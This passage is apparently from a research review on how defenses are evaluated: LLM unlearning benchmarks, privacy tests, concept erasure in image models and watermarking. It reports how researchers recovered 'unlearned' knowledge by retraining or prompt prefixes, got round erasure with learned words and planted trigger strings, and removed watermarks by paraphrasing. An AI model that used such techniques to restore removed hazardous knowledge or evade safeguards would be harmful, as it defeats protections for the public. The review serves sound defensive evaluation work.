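For WMDP, the team took general-knowledge questions that a model should still be able to answer and replaced a random wrong option in each with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in the forget data. The correct answer stayed in place, so the questions should have been no harder, and the original model generally did slightly better on them. The accuracy of RMU, a version of the WMDP paper's method with slightly different scores, fell by about 28 percentage points across all subjects and by nearly 30 in college biology, to around the level of guessing. A variant trained further for robustness did worse than guessing in every category.

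In most of these failures, unlearning damaged what the model was supposed to keep. The results on the edited WMDP questions show that unlearning made the model fragile, not that dangerous knowledge remained. The ECO example is a leak, but the team reports no leak rate for the paired questions. For an ordinary user, the experiments are therefore stronger evidence that unlearning harms the rest of the model than that it fails to remove the targeted knowledge.

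Other results show that a system can score well without forgetting anything. The team put a simple filter around a model that still contained information about all the TOFU authors. If a forgotten author's full name appeared in the question or the answer, the filter replaced the answer with a refusal. It blocked every forbidden question in the 1% and 5% settings and 99.7% in the 10% setting, and it blocked no questions about retained authors. The only miss was a question and answer that gave just the author's last name.

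ECO's classifier relied on a quirk of the WMDP test. The testing software starts each question with a line that names its subject, and the names of harmless subjects often included the word "college". Without that line, the classifier was right 37% of the time, which is worse than chance. ECO's developers had trained it on the test questions instead of the separate forget data the benchmark provides.

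Thaker and colleagues trained a classifier to screen questions for an unmodified model. They used half of the WMDP and MMLU questions for training and the other half for testing.

| System | WMDP biology (lower is better) | WMDP cybersecurity (lower is better) | MMLU overall (higher is better) | MMLU virology (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 63.7% | 44.0% | 58.1% | 52.4% |
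| RMU | 31.2% | 28.2% | 57.1% | 25.9% |
| Classifier in front of the original model | 31.7% | 39.8% | 54.1% | 49.4% |

The classifier does about as well as RMU on biology and preserves far more ordinary virology knowledge, but it does much worse on cybersecurity. The model still contains all the dangerous knowledge, so anyone who gets past the classifier or holds the weights can reach it. The biology scores don't show that the two systems offer very different protection against such people.

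Thaker and colleagues say that screening questions can be a good solution in practice, but they object to tuning a screen on the same questions that are later used to measure it. On another benchmark, PKU-SafeRLHF, they found two papers that claimed success on the same test set used for training, although the benchmark supplies separate questions for testing.

### How the warnings got lost

Thaker and colleagues say that most papers using these benchmarks cite them "uncritically as measures of success", despite the warnings that came with them. Li and colleagues had cautioned that testing only on WMDP "may yield a false sense of model safety after unlearning". Thaker and colleagues list four papers that tested only on WMDP, but one is titled *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, so it seems unlikely to be a case of false confidence. They again give examples but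 no count for their broader claim about uncritical citation.

The warnings were probably easier to miss because of where they appeared. The WMDP paper's warning about false safety is in an appendix, and the Harry Potter paper's warning about adversarial prompts is in the conclusion. Neither abstract mentions them, which was also usual in the medical papers.

A benchmark's scores are also easier to repeat than its warnings. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports a forget quality of 0.99 in TOFU's 1% setting and describes it as close to the upper bound of 1.0. This is a real improvement on the original methods, none of which reached 0.05 there, but a reader can't tell from the score alone that it rests on 40 questions about two invented people. By late 2025, *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) called TOFU the "de facto testbed" for unlearning in language models.

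Thaker and colleagues also blame the warnings themselves, which they find too vague for readers to know what they *can* conclude from a score. That criticism is fair for TOFU's remark that "not all scenarios are covered", but less so for the WMDP paper's exclusion of models with downloadable weights, because a later author could have copied that limit in one sentence next to the score.

They recommend that every unlearning paper define a threat model, and suggest what it might specify:

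- whether users ask typical questions, the worst questions that still look ordinary, or arbitrary strings of text
- whether they can download the weights or train the model further
- what the interface returns and how many queries it allows
- whether they also have the model from before unlearning, and can compare the two

They add that restricting access to the weights is more realistic than restricting what people may ask. A paper that tests only one set of questions in effect makes the less realistic assumption that people's questions are restricted.

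### Privacy and the most exposed person

Unlearning for privacy has to stop an attacker from learning whether someone's data was ever used, which membership inference attacks try to work out from a model's behavior. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) studied these attacks on five training methods meant to protect everyone in the data, not on unlearning. Researchers have since found the problems described in that paper in tests of unlearning too.

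The main problem is averaging. Aerni and colleagues imagine a "defense" that announces whether one particular person is in the training data and protects everyone else perfectly. Let TPR be the share of members that an attack identifies and FPR the share of non-members that it wrongly accuses. Over a dataset D, any attack on this defense satisfies

TPR ≤ FPR + 1/|D|.

With 50,000 records, the second term is 0.002 percentage points. A standard test would find almost no leak, even though one person has no privacy.

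A milder version of this occurs in real data. The team used 20,000 models trained on random halves of CIFAR-10 and set the attack to wrongly flag at most 0.1% of non-members as members. It identified about 4% of members on average, but it identified the most exposed picture 99.9% of the time. The most exposed pictures tended to have a wrong label or an unusual subject, such as a ship on land.

Training thousands of models for each defense would take too much compute. The team therefore planted 500 pictures chosen to be as exposed as the worst real ones, trained 64 models per defense, and measured the attack only on the planted pictures. They also adapted the attack where a defense called for it. Measured leakage rose by a factor of 2 to more than 50. One defense, which trains its final model only on synthetic pictures, had looked the most private of the five in the standard test. In the new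 test, the attack identified 72.2% of its planted members, the second-worst result.

Another defense, SELENA, depends on an assumption that its developers stated but did not test. SELENA trains several models on overlapping parts of the data, and the final model learns about each picture only from models that were not trained on it. The developers proved that someone who queries the ensemble only on a given picture learns nothing about it. The proof ignores near-duplicates, and in an appendix the developers conjectured that harmful cases would be rare in practice. Aerni and colleagues found mislabeled or ambiguous pictures with near-duplicates in CIFAR-10. When they planted such pairs, the attack identified 52.7% of members, compared with 13.8% for mislabeled pictures without a duplicate.

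The team reports that leakage was underestimated by "an order of magnitude", a figure that combines two corrections. For HAMP, a defense that hides how confident the model is, a standard attack identified 2.1% of members and an adapted one almost three times as many. Measuring only the most exposed pictures then raised the figure to around 30%. The first increase shows a flaw in the original test even if the HAMP paper promised only average protection. The second shows a flaw only if the paper promised to protect each individual, which most people would expect from a privacy defense.

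The result is also limited because Aerni and colleagues compared against their own rerun of a standard test, not the numbers in the original papers. One of the five methods was never explicitly a privacy defense, and all the experiments used CIFAR-10. Still, the team compared the defenses with a fair baseline, DP-SGD, which adds noise during training. DP-SGD can come with a mathematical guarantee, but the team used so little noise that the guarantee was meaningless. Defenses with similar accuracy leaked at least 5.5 times as much as DP-SGD.

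Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) make a similar case about unlearning in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*. They find that nearly all tests average over randomly chosen records, which underestimates the risk to the records a model has memorized best. Their attack tries to distinguish records that a model has unlearned from records it was not trained on. Against one common unlearning method, it identified at least 20% of unlearned pictures and up to 54% of unlearned short text sequences, while wrongly flagging 1% of the other records. Guessing would identify 1%. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Aerni and colleagues, who allowed a tenth as many false positives.

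They also separate privacy from what they call efficacy, meaning how closely the unlearned model matches a retrained one. Many papers check efficacy by comparing the two models' accuracy, but models with the same accuracy can treat individual records differently. *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026) notes that most privacy tests compare against a retrained model, and proposes a test that needs only the unlearned model's outputs. That would be useful where retraining is too expensive, which is usually why people use unlearning.

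### Attackers who retrain the model

The WMDP paper left out attackers who hold the weights, and later work confirmed that this exclusion matters. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment on a model that had unlearned the WMDP biology material with RMU. The model answered 29.9% of the questions correctly. After further training on five examples from the *retain* set, it answered 62.4% correctly, close to the original model's 64.4%. This break falls outside the WMDP paper's scope. Five harmless examples could hardly have taught the model so much biology, so the knowledge must still have been in the model.

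Longer retraining is harder to interpret because the model may learn from the test. Feng and colleagues showed this with Phi-1.5, a model released before the TOFU authors were invented. They trained it on multiple-choice questions about some of the authors, and its accuracy on questions about the others rose significantly. Facts about one invented person can't be inferred from facts about another, so the model must have picked up patterns in how the questions were written. A relearning test on TOFU could therefore appear to recover knowledge that the model never had.

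The WMDP paper's own retraining experiment has a related ambiguity. According to the text, the team retrained the model on the cybersecurity retain data, but according to the figure caption, they used the forget data. The recovery would suggest that knowledge had survived if they used the retain data, but with the forget data the model might have learned it again.

Feng and colleagues suspect that prompt searches can also add information. In earlier work, a 100-token prefix raised an unlearned model's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions to nearly 55%. They estimate that encoding that many correct answers takes about

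1,300 × 2 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits,

since choosing among four options takes two bits. A prefix of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500 bits, so in principle it could contain the answers. They then optimized a prefix on a model that had memorized the test and gave it to the original model, whose accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

This argument is weaker than the one about retraining. The estimate shows that a prefix could hold the answers, but the search in the earlier work used fewer than ten questions and gave the prefix no obvious source for the answers to the others. A prefix could also raise a model's score by helping it use information it already contained. Comparison with a model that never learned the material would help distinguish these two explanations. *Harry Potter is Still Here!* (2025), which uses automated prompt searches to test four unlearning methods,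 includes a model that was never trained on the books as a reference for how well each method works.

The format of the test also affects the result. Feng and colleagues found that relearning usually took fewer examples when the examples were in the same format as the unlearning data. The prompt search nearly restored the original accuracy when they scored the model's choice of letter, but helped little when they scored the text of its answers. The same evaluation could therefore overstate a danger in one format and miss it in another.

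Recent papers differ in how they treat an attacker who retrains the model. Naderloui and colleagues exclude such an attacker in a clearly labeled paragraph. Their attacker can query the final model and knows the training and unlearning methods, but has neither the model's weights nor the model from before unlearning. Their tests match this threat model, which suits a company that keeps its models private but wouldn't suit a model whose earlier version anyone could have downloaded.

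In *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, Ha, Park and Yoon (2026) explicitly include this attacker. They study image classifiers made to forget a whole class, such as one person's face, and specify an attacker with full access to the model and a few pictures of that person. Earlier relearning tests had mostly failed on such classifiers, which could have been mistaken for evidence of safety. A new test designed for these classifiers restored much of the lost accuracy across several unlearning methods, sometimes from a single picture, and reduced accuracy on the other classes by at most one percentage point.

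They also propose a defense, Spotter, which they describe as "neutralizing" this attack. Spotter is trained to scatter the internal features that the attack relies on, so its success against that attack is weak evidence that it would stop an attacker who can do anything with the weights. They note that the attacker will often be the company that runs the service. That company could also keep a copy of the old model, which no unlearning method can prevent.

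*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) names relearning as a privacy threat because models stay in use for a long time. As its title suggests, it tries to make relearning slower. Measuring the delay tests this better than asking the model questions about the forgotten material, but a delay only protects against attackers who give up before it ends. Athalye and colleagues made the same objection to image defenses that relied on attacks being slow to compute. A paper that claims to delay relearning needs to state how much compute and how many examples the attacker has.

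## Concept erasure in image generators

Developers also try to remove material from text-to-image models, which generate a picture from a written description, or prompt. These models learn from pictures gathered from the web, so they can imitate living artists, depict real people and produce sexual images. Concept erasure changes a trained model so that it stops generating a chosen style, person, object or type of content. Like unlearning in language models, it appeals to developers because it takes far less computation than retraining on cleaned data.

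### What erasure changes

Most of this research uses Stable Diffusion, a family of models with downloadable weights. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) describes its main parts. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers. A denoiser starts from random noise and removes a little at each step, guided by those numbers, and a decoder turns the result into a picture.

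Some erasure methods retrain part of the model, some calculate new weights directly from a formula, and others leave the weights alone and intervene while the model draws. Methods that retrain the denoiser typically minimize

‖ε_θ(z, c_erase) − ε_0(z, c_target)‖²,

where z is the noisy picture, ε_0 is the noise the original model predicts in it, and ε_θ is the edited model's prediction. The encoded prompts c_erase and c_target stand for the unwanted concept and a harmless replacement. If these are "Van Gogh" and "artist", the edited model learns to treat a request for a Van Gogh as a request for any artist's work. Nothing in the formula concerns other inputs that might lead to the same pictures.

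Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, therefore distinguish two ways in which erasure might work. In guidance-based avoidance, the model steers away from the concept when prompted but could still draw it. In destruction-based removal, the model becomes unlikely to draw the concept whatever the input. Bayes' rule gives one way to write the difference. For a picture x and a prompt c,

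p(x | c) ∝ p(x) · p(c | x).

Avoidance changes the second factor, which links prompts to pictures. Removal lowers p(x) itself for every picture of the concept.

An ordinary prompt can't distinguish the two cases, because in both the model generates a coherent picture of something else. It also does this when given a string of random letters.

### What the original papers said about attackers

Erasure methods commonly assume that people reach the model only through ordinary text prompts. This assumption is easy to miss because it is part of how researchers define success. In their survey, Kim and Qi define the goal as a condition on prompts that include the erased concept, but elsewhere they say that erasure prevents the concept "across all inputs".

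*M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) describes two common uses that fall outside this assumption and require no hostile intent. People personalize a model by teaching it a made-up word for the subject of a few photographs. They also edit pictures by converting them into noise and having the model redraw them.

An early paper, *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues, 2023), was open about most of this. Its method overwrote specific concepts with general ones, such as Grumpy Cat with "cat", in about five minutes each. It also cut the average share of near-copies of eight memorized pictures from 60.1% to 0.3%. The limitations section gives no guarantee against a "different, distant text prompt", and shows that a model with Van Gogh's style removed still painted *Starry Night* when asked for it by title. It also says that someone with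 the weights could put a concept back, and that someone without them might, by repeated searching, find a prompt that still produces it.

Kumari and colleagues disclosed many more limitations than they tested. Their only robustness test was against small spelling mistakes, and the version of the method that edited only the text embedding did worse on it. The abstract says that the method "can successfully prevent the generation of the ablated concept" and mentions none of the limitations.

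The paper that introduced Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), a widely used method from the same year, made stronger claims. *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Pham, Marshall and colleagues, 2023) quotes it as promising to "permanently remove" concepts from the weights and calling the method "not easy to circumvent". The first claim is about what the model contains, so it can be tested without naming an attacker. The second is about security, and the quoted words don't specify which attackers it covers.

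### Seven methods in 2023

Pham and colleagues tested all seven erasure methods they could find for Stable Diffusion up to September 2023. They assumed an attacker who has the erased model's weights but cannot change them, knows the erasure method, and has example pictures of the concept. This attacker learns an artificial word that makes the model generate images of the concept.

All seven methods worked against ordinary prompts. For ten kinds of object, a classifier recognized the erased object in 9.9% of pictures with ordinary prompts and 57.9% when the attacker used learned words, averaged across the methods. For two celebrities, the rate rose from 8.2% to 67.1%. The two methods that intervene during image generation would have looked robust if the team had run only the standard attack for learning such words, which failed against both, but the team adapted the attack to each method.

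The paper's statement that all seven methods can be "fully circumvented" is too strong. Against Forget-Me-Not, one of the seven, the attack never recovered the church or the English springer spaniel, and it recovered the chain saw in only 0.2% of pictures. The attack still raised the average for that method from 3.9% to 44.6%.

The attacker Pham and colleagues describe is not very realistic, because someone who holds the weights would probably just retrain the model, which they call trivial. Limiting the attacker to learned words does make the attack a better test of what the model contains, provided that a learned word can't add anything new to the model. To check this, they trained two small models on handwritten digits, one of them without a particular digit. Learned words worked much worse for the missing digit.

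The result is a break outside scope for Kumari and colleagues, whose limitations section cites the personalization technique that the attack builds on. For the claim that ESD is hard to circumvent, the result is closest to a break without stated scope. It is also direct evidence against the claim that removal is permanent.

### Tests beyond the prompt

Lu and colleagues tested seven versions of six methods on ten objects and three art styles. The table gives the share of pictures in which a classifier recognized the erased concept. The last column gives the share of unrelated concepts it still recognized. For the fourth column, the original model ran the first 10 of 50 steps and the model with the concept erased ran the rest.

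| Method | Ordinary prompt | Learned word | Picture begun by the original model | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Task vectors | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

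The methods differ by less than five percentage points with ordinary prompts, but by about 70 with learned words. The three that best resist learned words also do the most damage to unrelated concepts, which suggests that removing a concept harms the rest of the model more than avoiding it does. However, these three may resist partly because they draw everything less well.

The fourth column is weaker evidence than the third, because a picture begun by the original model already contains some of the concept. Tests of unlearned language models have the same problem when the test itself supplies the missing information. Lu and colleagues also added extra noise during image generation, ran the fourth-column test several times and kept the picture closest to the erased concept, which makes a positive result more likely. They acknowledge that the two categories are not absolute and that it is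 often unclear what ideal erasure is. For instance, it isn't obvious whether erasing Van Gogh should also erase Edvard Munch.

In most of these failures, the break was outside the paper's stated scope or the paper stated no scope. RECE's 58.2% comes closest to a break inside scope, because RECE works by repeatedly finding and removing learned inputs that bring the concept back. STEREO was also built to resist adversarial inputs, and it largely did so in tests with learned words. Its weaker result came from a different kind of input, half-finished pictures.

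Weng and colleagues tested three methods on ten everyday categories, such as airplanes and dogs, and counted how often the erased concept appeared. The unedited model drew the requested concept 96.1% of the time.

| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Prompt designed to get around erasure | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Word learned on the original model | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
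| Word learned on the erased model | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Picture converted to noise by the original model | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
| Picture converted to noise by the erased model | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |

Receler was trained against adversarial prompts and withstood them here. Its failures came from the other kinds of input, so those breaks fall outside a claim about prompts. ESD and UCE had no such training, and for them even the second row is probably a break without a stated scope.

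The last two rows should be read differently because the tester starts with a picture of an airplane, converts it to noise, and gets an airplane back with an empty prompt. A model never trained on airplanes might produce the same result, since the noise preserves much of the picture. Weng and colleagues don't report testing such a model. The result matters to a company that doesn't want its photo editor to output certain content, but it is weak evidence about what has been erased from the model.

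They also propose a defense that replaces the relevant part of the noise while the model generates an image. It cuts the figures in the last row to between 35.1% and 54.4%. But the defense is an add-on, so an attacker who has the model could leave it out.

Figures from different teams are hard to compare, even for ordinary prompts. Pham and colleagues measured a 0.2% failure rate for ESD on objects, while the rate here is 26.5%, but the two tests used different objects and different ways of recognizing them.

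### Concepts hidden before erasure

All these tests assume that nobody tampered with the model before erasure. *Erased but Not Forgotten* (Braun, Grebe and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who tampers with it first, linking a meaningless string of letters to a concept that someone is likely to erase later. After a well-meaning third party applies an erasure method, the attacker types the string to try to bring the concept back.

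Their paper has the most explicit threat model of the four re-evaluations. It separates attackers who can only publish mislabeled pictures, hoping a developer will train on them, from those who can edit the text encoder or the whole model. It also identifies the defender and requires the altered model to behave normally on other prompts.

They tested six methods, three of which (RECE, Receler and AdvUnlearn) are claimed to resist attackers. The string brought back an erased celebrity in 19% to 82% of pictures under the strongest form of tampering, depending on the method. For erased objects the average was 71.6%, where chance would be 10%. Against RECE, attackers who only supplied mislabeled pictures, as 1% of the training data, brought back celebrities about as often as the strongest tampering did (80.2% and 79.7%), but they almost never succeeded against AdvUnlearn (0.3%). Receler resisted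 the strongest attack best, but even without tampering it reduced the model's accuracy on other celebrities from 91.6% to 67.4%.

This attack doesn't fit neatly into the three kinds of break. The attacker triggers the planted link with ordinary text, so a claim to resist every prompt would be false. But a method can resist prompts that exploit what erasure leaves behind and still fail against a link planted beforehand. Braun and colleagues know of no earlier work that used planted links to get around erasure, so the original researchers probably hadn't considered such an attacker. These are therefore mostly breaks without stated scope, and they are weak grounds for criticizing the papers. Stating the assumption of a clean starting model would still help anyone who downloads a model from a public site and then erases something from it.

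### Two papers from 2026

Recent papers are more explicit about robustness, but they differ in how much they claim. *AEGIS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026; not the team behind the WMDP benchmark) claims robustness against adversarial prompts, which it defines as resisting reactivation of erased concepts, even through related wording. In its main test for nudity, three prompt attacks succeeded 12.1%, 8.5% and 3.5% of the time against AEGIS, compared with 87.9%, 73.2% and 69.7% against ESD.

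The tests match the claim, since both concern prompts, but they don't show how the method handles learned words or existing pictures. Training generates adversarial prompts by minimizing nearly the same quantity the paper uses to describe prompt attacks, so good results against such attacks are partly expected. The third attack builds its prompts differently, which makes the 3.5% result more informative.

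On the second attack, AEGIS has only a small advantage over the next-best method, SalUn, at 8.5% against 11.3%. If the test used 142 prompts, which would fit these percentages, the gap is four prompts and could easily be chance. AEGIS has a much clearer advantage in picture quality, scoring 17.4 against SalUn's 33.6 on a standard measure where lower is better.

In *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026) aim to erase one concept, such as Barack Obama, without degrading pictures of others, such as Will Smith. They state that they do not optimize for adversarial robustness, but they ran two attacks, on nudity only. A search for adversarial prompts succeeded 83% of the time against their method, compared with 88% to 92% against four other methods without robustness training and 8% against STEREO. The attack of Pham and colleagues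 succeeded 20% of the time.

The second figure, 20%, is weak evidence of robustness. An attacker who can submit invented words should do at least as well as one limited to real text, so the much lower figure resembles the "hardness inversion" that Gilmer and colleagues took as a sign of a faulty test. The figure may be lower because the prompt search starts afresh for each test prompt, while the other attack learns a single word for all of them. Lu and colleagues found the opposite order for UCE, with 71.2% for learned words and 26.8% for prompts.

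In the limitations section, Chatthee and colleagues write that the model "may still remain vulnerable to adversarial attacks", which is a mild description of attacks that succeed 83% of the time. The main text does report that figure and makes the method's purpose clear. They give less attention to their assumptions about what an attacker with full access would do. They compare only methods that edit the weights, so that erasure "remains effective even under full access to the edited model", but neither of their two attacks retrains the model. Kumari and colleagues had warned in 2023 that someone with full access could do this.

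### Whether robustness tests are routine

There appears to be no published count of how many erasure papers test against attackers. In the main table of Kim and Qi's survey, six of the 26 one-line method descriptions mention robustness or adversarial inputs, which gives a rough idea of how many methods aim to resist attackers. The share of papers that test against attackers could be higher, because a method without that aim may still have been tested, as the Push–Pull paper shows.

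Both 2026 papers reuse attacks and test protocols from earlier work, which suggests that some robustness testing is now expected, at least for nudity. Two papers are too few to show how common such testing is. Sharing attacks also hasn't made results consistent. Under the same prompt attack and with the same concept erased, ESD failed 73% of the time in one paper and 92% in the other.

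## Watermarks for generated content

A watermark hides a signal in a model's output so that someone with the right detector can later recognize it, whereas erasure and unlearning try to stop the model from producing certain material. *SoK*, a watermarking review with the same short title as the reviews of backdoor defenses and adversarial examples, lists uses such as tracing misinformation, catching students who hand in machine-written essays and keeping machine-made text out of future training data. These uses involve different opponents. A student has a reason to remove the watermark, while a company that filters training data mostly deals with people who never think about it.

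### Embedding and detection

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing among many candidates. KGW, a well-known text scheme, labels a random part of the vocabulary "green" before each choice and makes the model somewhat more likely to pick a green token. Readers notice nothing, but a detector with the secret key can count the green tokens. If a share g of the vocabulary is green, and G of the T tokens in a text are green, the detector's score is

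z = (G − gT) / √(T · g · (1 − g)),

the number of standard deviations above what unmarked text would give. With half the vocabulary green, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should have about 100 green ones, give or take seven. A text with 144 scores 6.2, which almost never happens by chance.

Some image watermarking schemes alter the generator so that every image it produces carries the mark. Others, including Google's, add the mark afterwards. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes an encoder that adds a faint pattern to the finished image and a decoder that scores how likely the pattern is to be present. Google had used the system on more than ten billion images and video frames.

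The detector flags anything that scores above a threshold. Its true positive rate is the share of marked outputs it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of unmarked outputs it flags. An attacker may try to get a marked output's score below the threshold (removal) or an unmarked output's score above it (forgery). Removal lets someone pass off a generated picture as a photograph. Forgery can make a company's model appear to be the source of an incriminating picture.

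### What a claim about removal has to specify

Let D be the detector, y a marked output, a(y) the attacker's altered version and Q a measure of quality. A claim to resist removal then has the form

Pr[ D flags a(y) ] ≥ τ for every attacker a in A with Q(a(y)) ≥ Q(y) − γ,

where D also flags at most a share α of unmarked outputs. A paper has to say what A, γ and α are.

The set A depends on the attacker's access to the detector. Fernandez's doctoral thesis, *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), adds a "no-box" attacker to the usual white-box and black-box ones. This attacker knows nothing about the system and never learns whether an attempt worked. Gowal and colleagues also consider how many queries the attacker can make and whether the attacker has both the marked and unmarked versions of a picture. Having both makes attacks much easier.

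Whether the attacker has another generator matters just as much. Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025), in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, tested Google's text watermark, SynthID-Text, on an open Google model. The detector flagged 82.0% of the watermarked texts, and 6.8% after a second model without a watermark had paraphrased them.

The allowed quality loss γ favors the attacker in practice. Gowal and colleagues point out that an attacker may accept visible damage to a picture, whereas a company wants its watermark to be invisible. A paper that counts an attack as successful only if the picture is undamaged therefore makes a narrower claim than it may seem to.

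The false positive rate α determines the detection threshold, which can change a test's result. Nemecek and colleagues added noise to five clips marked with AudioSeal, Meta's audio watermarking scheme, and the mark fell below the published threshold of 0.5 in four of them. When they lowered the threshold to 0.127, which gives a false positive rate of about 1%, the detector flagged 93.4% of 500 noisy clips. The lower threshold can't explain the whole difference, since the detector would have flagged only two of the original five clips at 0.127.

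### What "robust" means

Gowal and colleagues call a watermark robust if it survives everyday changes. They chose 30 such changes, including compression, rotation, filters and added text, partly because anyone can make them on a phone or in a social media app. They discuss deliberate attacks separately, under "security".

In *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) treat deliberate removal as a matter of robustness and use "security" mainly for forgery and misuse. A mark that survives compression but not a determined attacker is therefore not robust by their definition, though it would be by one that covers only ordinary distortions. They find that many existing methods withstand only basic distortions.

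In mathematical work, "robust" has a third meaning. Unigram, a variant of KGW, is provably robust to a limited number of edits, but a thorough paraphrase can exceed that number without looking like an attack.

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023, a different team from the two Zhang teams mentioned earlier) defines clearer terms. A weak watermark resists a specified set of changes, while a strong one resists every attacker with limited computing power, unless the attacker noticeably lowers the content's quality. All the guarantees above are weak in this sense, except resistance to a determined attacker.

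Nemecek and colleagues sort changes to watermarked content into three tiers by who makes them and why. The lowest tier is routine editing, the middle is deliberate removal or forgery with limited resources, and the highest is an attacker without limits, whom they exclude. They place paraphrasing in the lowest tier, although it is also the obvious way for a student to remove a watermark, and the detector receives the same text in both cases.

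### Google's schemes and later tests

The SynthID-Image paper states its scope more fully than most of the defense papers discussed so far. It covers attacks that remove or forge the watermark, steal the model or extract secret keys, and says that perfect security is impossible. Its main goal is to make black-box attacks "computationally infeasible at scale", which it calls more achievable than stopping a determined attacker with full access.

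The published tests cover a different part of that scope. Gowal and colleagues ran SynthID-O, a version available to partners, on 10,000 photographs with a false positive rate of 0.1%. It flagged 99.98% of marked pictures after the 30 everyday changes, and 99.72% when each change was at its most severe. The best competing scheme flagged 90.62% and 83.37%. The team says it tested known deliberate attacks and trained the system to resist them, but the results section gives no success rates for those attacks.

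The assumption about attackers is therefore stated, but readers can't see how well the system did against those attackers. The phrase "infeasible at scale" is also not tied to any number of queries or cost, so it is unclear what result would refute it. No one appears to have independently tested the deployed image detector. Nemecek and colleagues left it out of their test because it gives outsiders only a yes or no, without a score.

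The researchers could test SynthID-Text because Google released it openly. The table gives their results for SynthID-Text and three schemes from Meta. Each row covers about 500 watermarked and 500 unwatermarked outputs, with the detection threshold set for a false positive rate of about 1% on unaltered outputs.

| Scheme | Change | Marked outputs flagged before | Marked outputs flagged after | Unmarked outputs flagged after |
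|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | Paraphrase | 86.6% | 6.4% | 2.4% |
| SynthID-Text | Summary | 86.6% | 32.9% | 27.5% |
| AudioSeal | Played 25% faster | 100% | 2.8% | 3.2% |
| AudioSeal | Noise | 100% | 93.4% | 0.0% |
| PixelSeal (images) | JPEG compression | 100% | 100% | 0.2% |
| PixelSeal (images) | Noise | 100% | 100% | 1.2% |
| VideoSeal | Played 25% faster | 100% | 100% | 1.0% |
| VideoSeal | Noise | 100% | 97.8% | 1.4% |

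The detector could barely tell summaries of marked text from summaries of unmarked text. It flagged a third of the former and 27.5% of the latter. Without the last column, the second row would suggest that a third of the marks survive summarizing. For the sped-up audio, the detector could not tell marked from unmarked at all.

These results would refute a claim that SynthID-Text survives paraphrasing, but not a claim about text that people copy unchanged. The texts were short, at most 200 tokens. Fernandez cites work showing that a detector can sometimes recognize marked text even after heavy paraphrasing, given enough words.

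### Why strong watermarks are impossible

Zhang and colleagues prove that no strong watermark can exist if the attacker has two abilities. The first is judging whether an altered output is as good a response to the prompt as the original. The second is making small random changes that preserve quality at least some of the time, where a long series of such changes can reach any other good response. The attacker doesn't need the key, the detector or any knowledge of the scheme.

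In the proof, the attacker keeps making random changes and discards any that lower the quality. After enough changes, the series settles into a fixed probability distribution over good responses, so the result hardly depends on the starting point. Mathematicians call this mixing. The distribution can't depend on the secret key, because the attacker doesn't use the key to make changes or to judge quality.

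If the detector's false positive rate is ε, it flags any output chosen independently of the key with probability at most ε. The attacker's final output is almost independent of the key, so it escapes detection with probability about 1 − ε. Removal therefore succeeds because the false positive rate is low, and a detector with a high rate would be useless.

The simpler version of the theorem guarantees the attacker only about a (1 − ε)/2 chance of success, or 45% when ε is 10%. It assumes mixing only among responses of at least median quality, and the attacker's starting watermarked output may fall below that. A fuller version assumes mixing over a wider range of responses and guarantees a chance as close to 1 − ε as desired.

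The assumption about mixing is the easiest to question. Zhang and colleagues argue that a watermark requires many good responses to choose from, since a prompt with a single correct answer leaves no room for either a watermark or random changes. This shows that many good responses exist for watermarked output, but not that small changes connect them or that an attacker could get from one to another in a reasonable time.

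Their experiments provide some evidence on this. Each p-value below is the average probability that an unmarked output would score as high. Another AI model compared the outputs before and after the attack and gave a quality score from −1 (strong preference for the original) to +1 (strong preference for the altered version).

| Scheme | Type | p-value before | p-value after | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
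| KGW | Text | 0.002 | 0.187 | −0.09 |
| Unigram | Text | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.208 | −0.08 |
| EXP | Text | under 0.0002 | 0.312 | −0.07 |
| Stable Signature | Image | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.059 | −0.09 |
| Invisible Watermark | Image | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.206 | −0.14 |

The loss of quality is small, but for text the team measured it only on successful attacks. Many attacks may also have failed despite the low averages. KGW's average score fell from 6.24 to 1.63, just below the threshold of 1.645 for a 5% false positive rate, so a fair share of the texts may still have scored above it. A higher threshold reduces false positives but makes the watermark easier to remove. Far fewer texts would have scored above 4, the threshold Nemecek and colleagues give for the original scheme.

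The attacker in the experiment broke Unigram with no limit on the number of edits. Unigram's proof remains valid because it covers only a limited number of edits.

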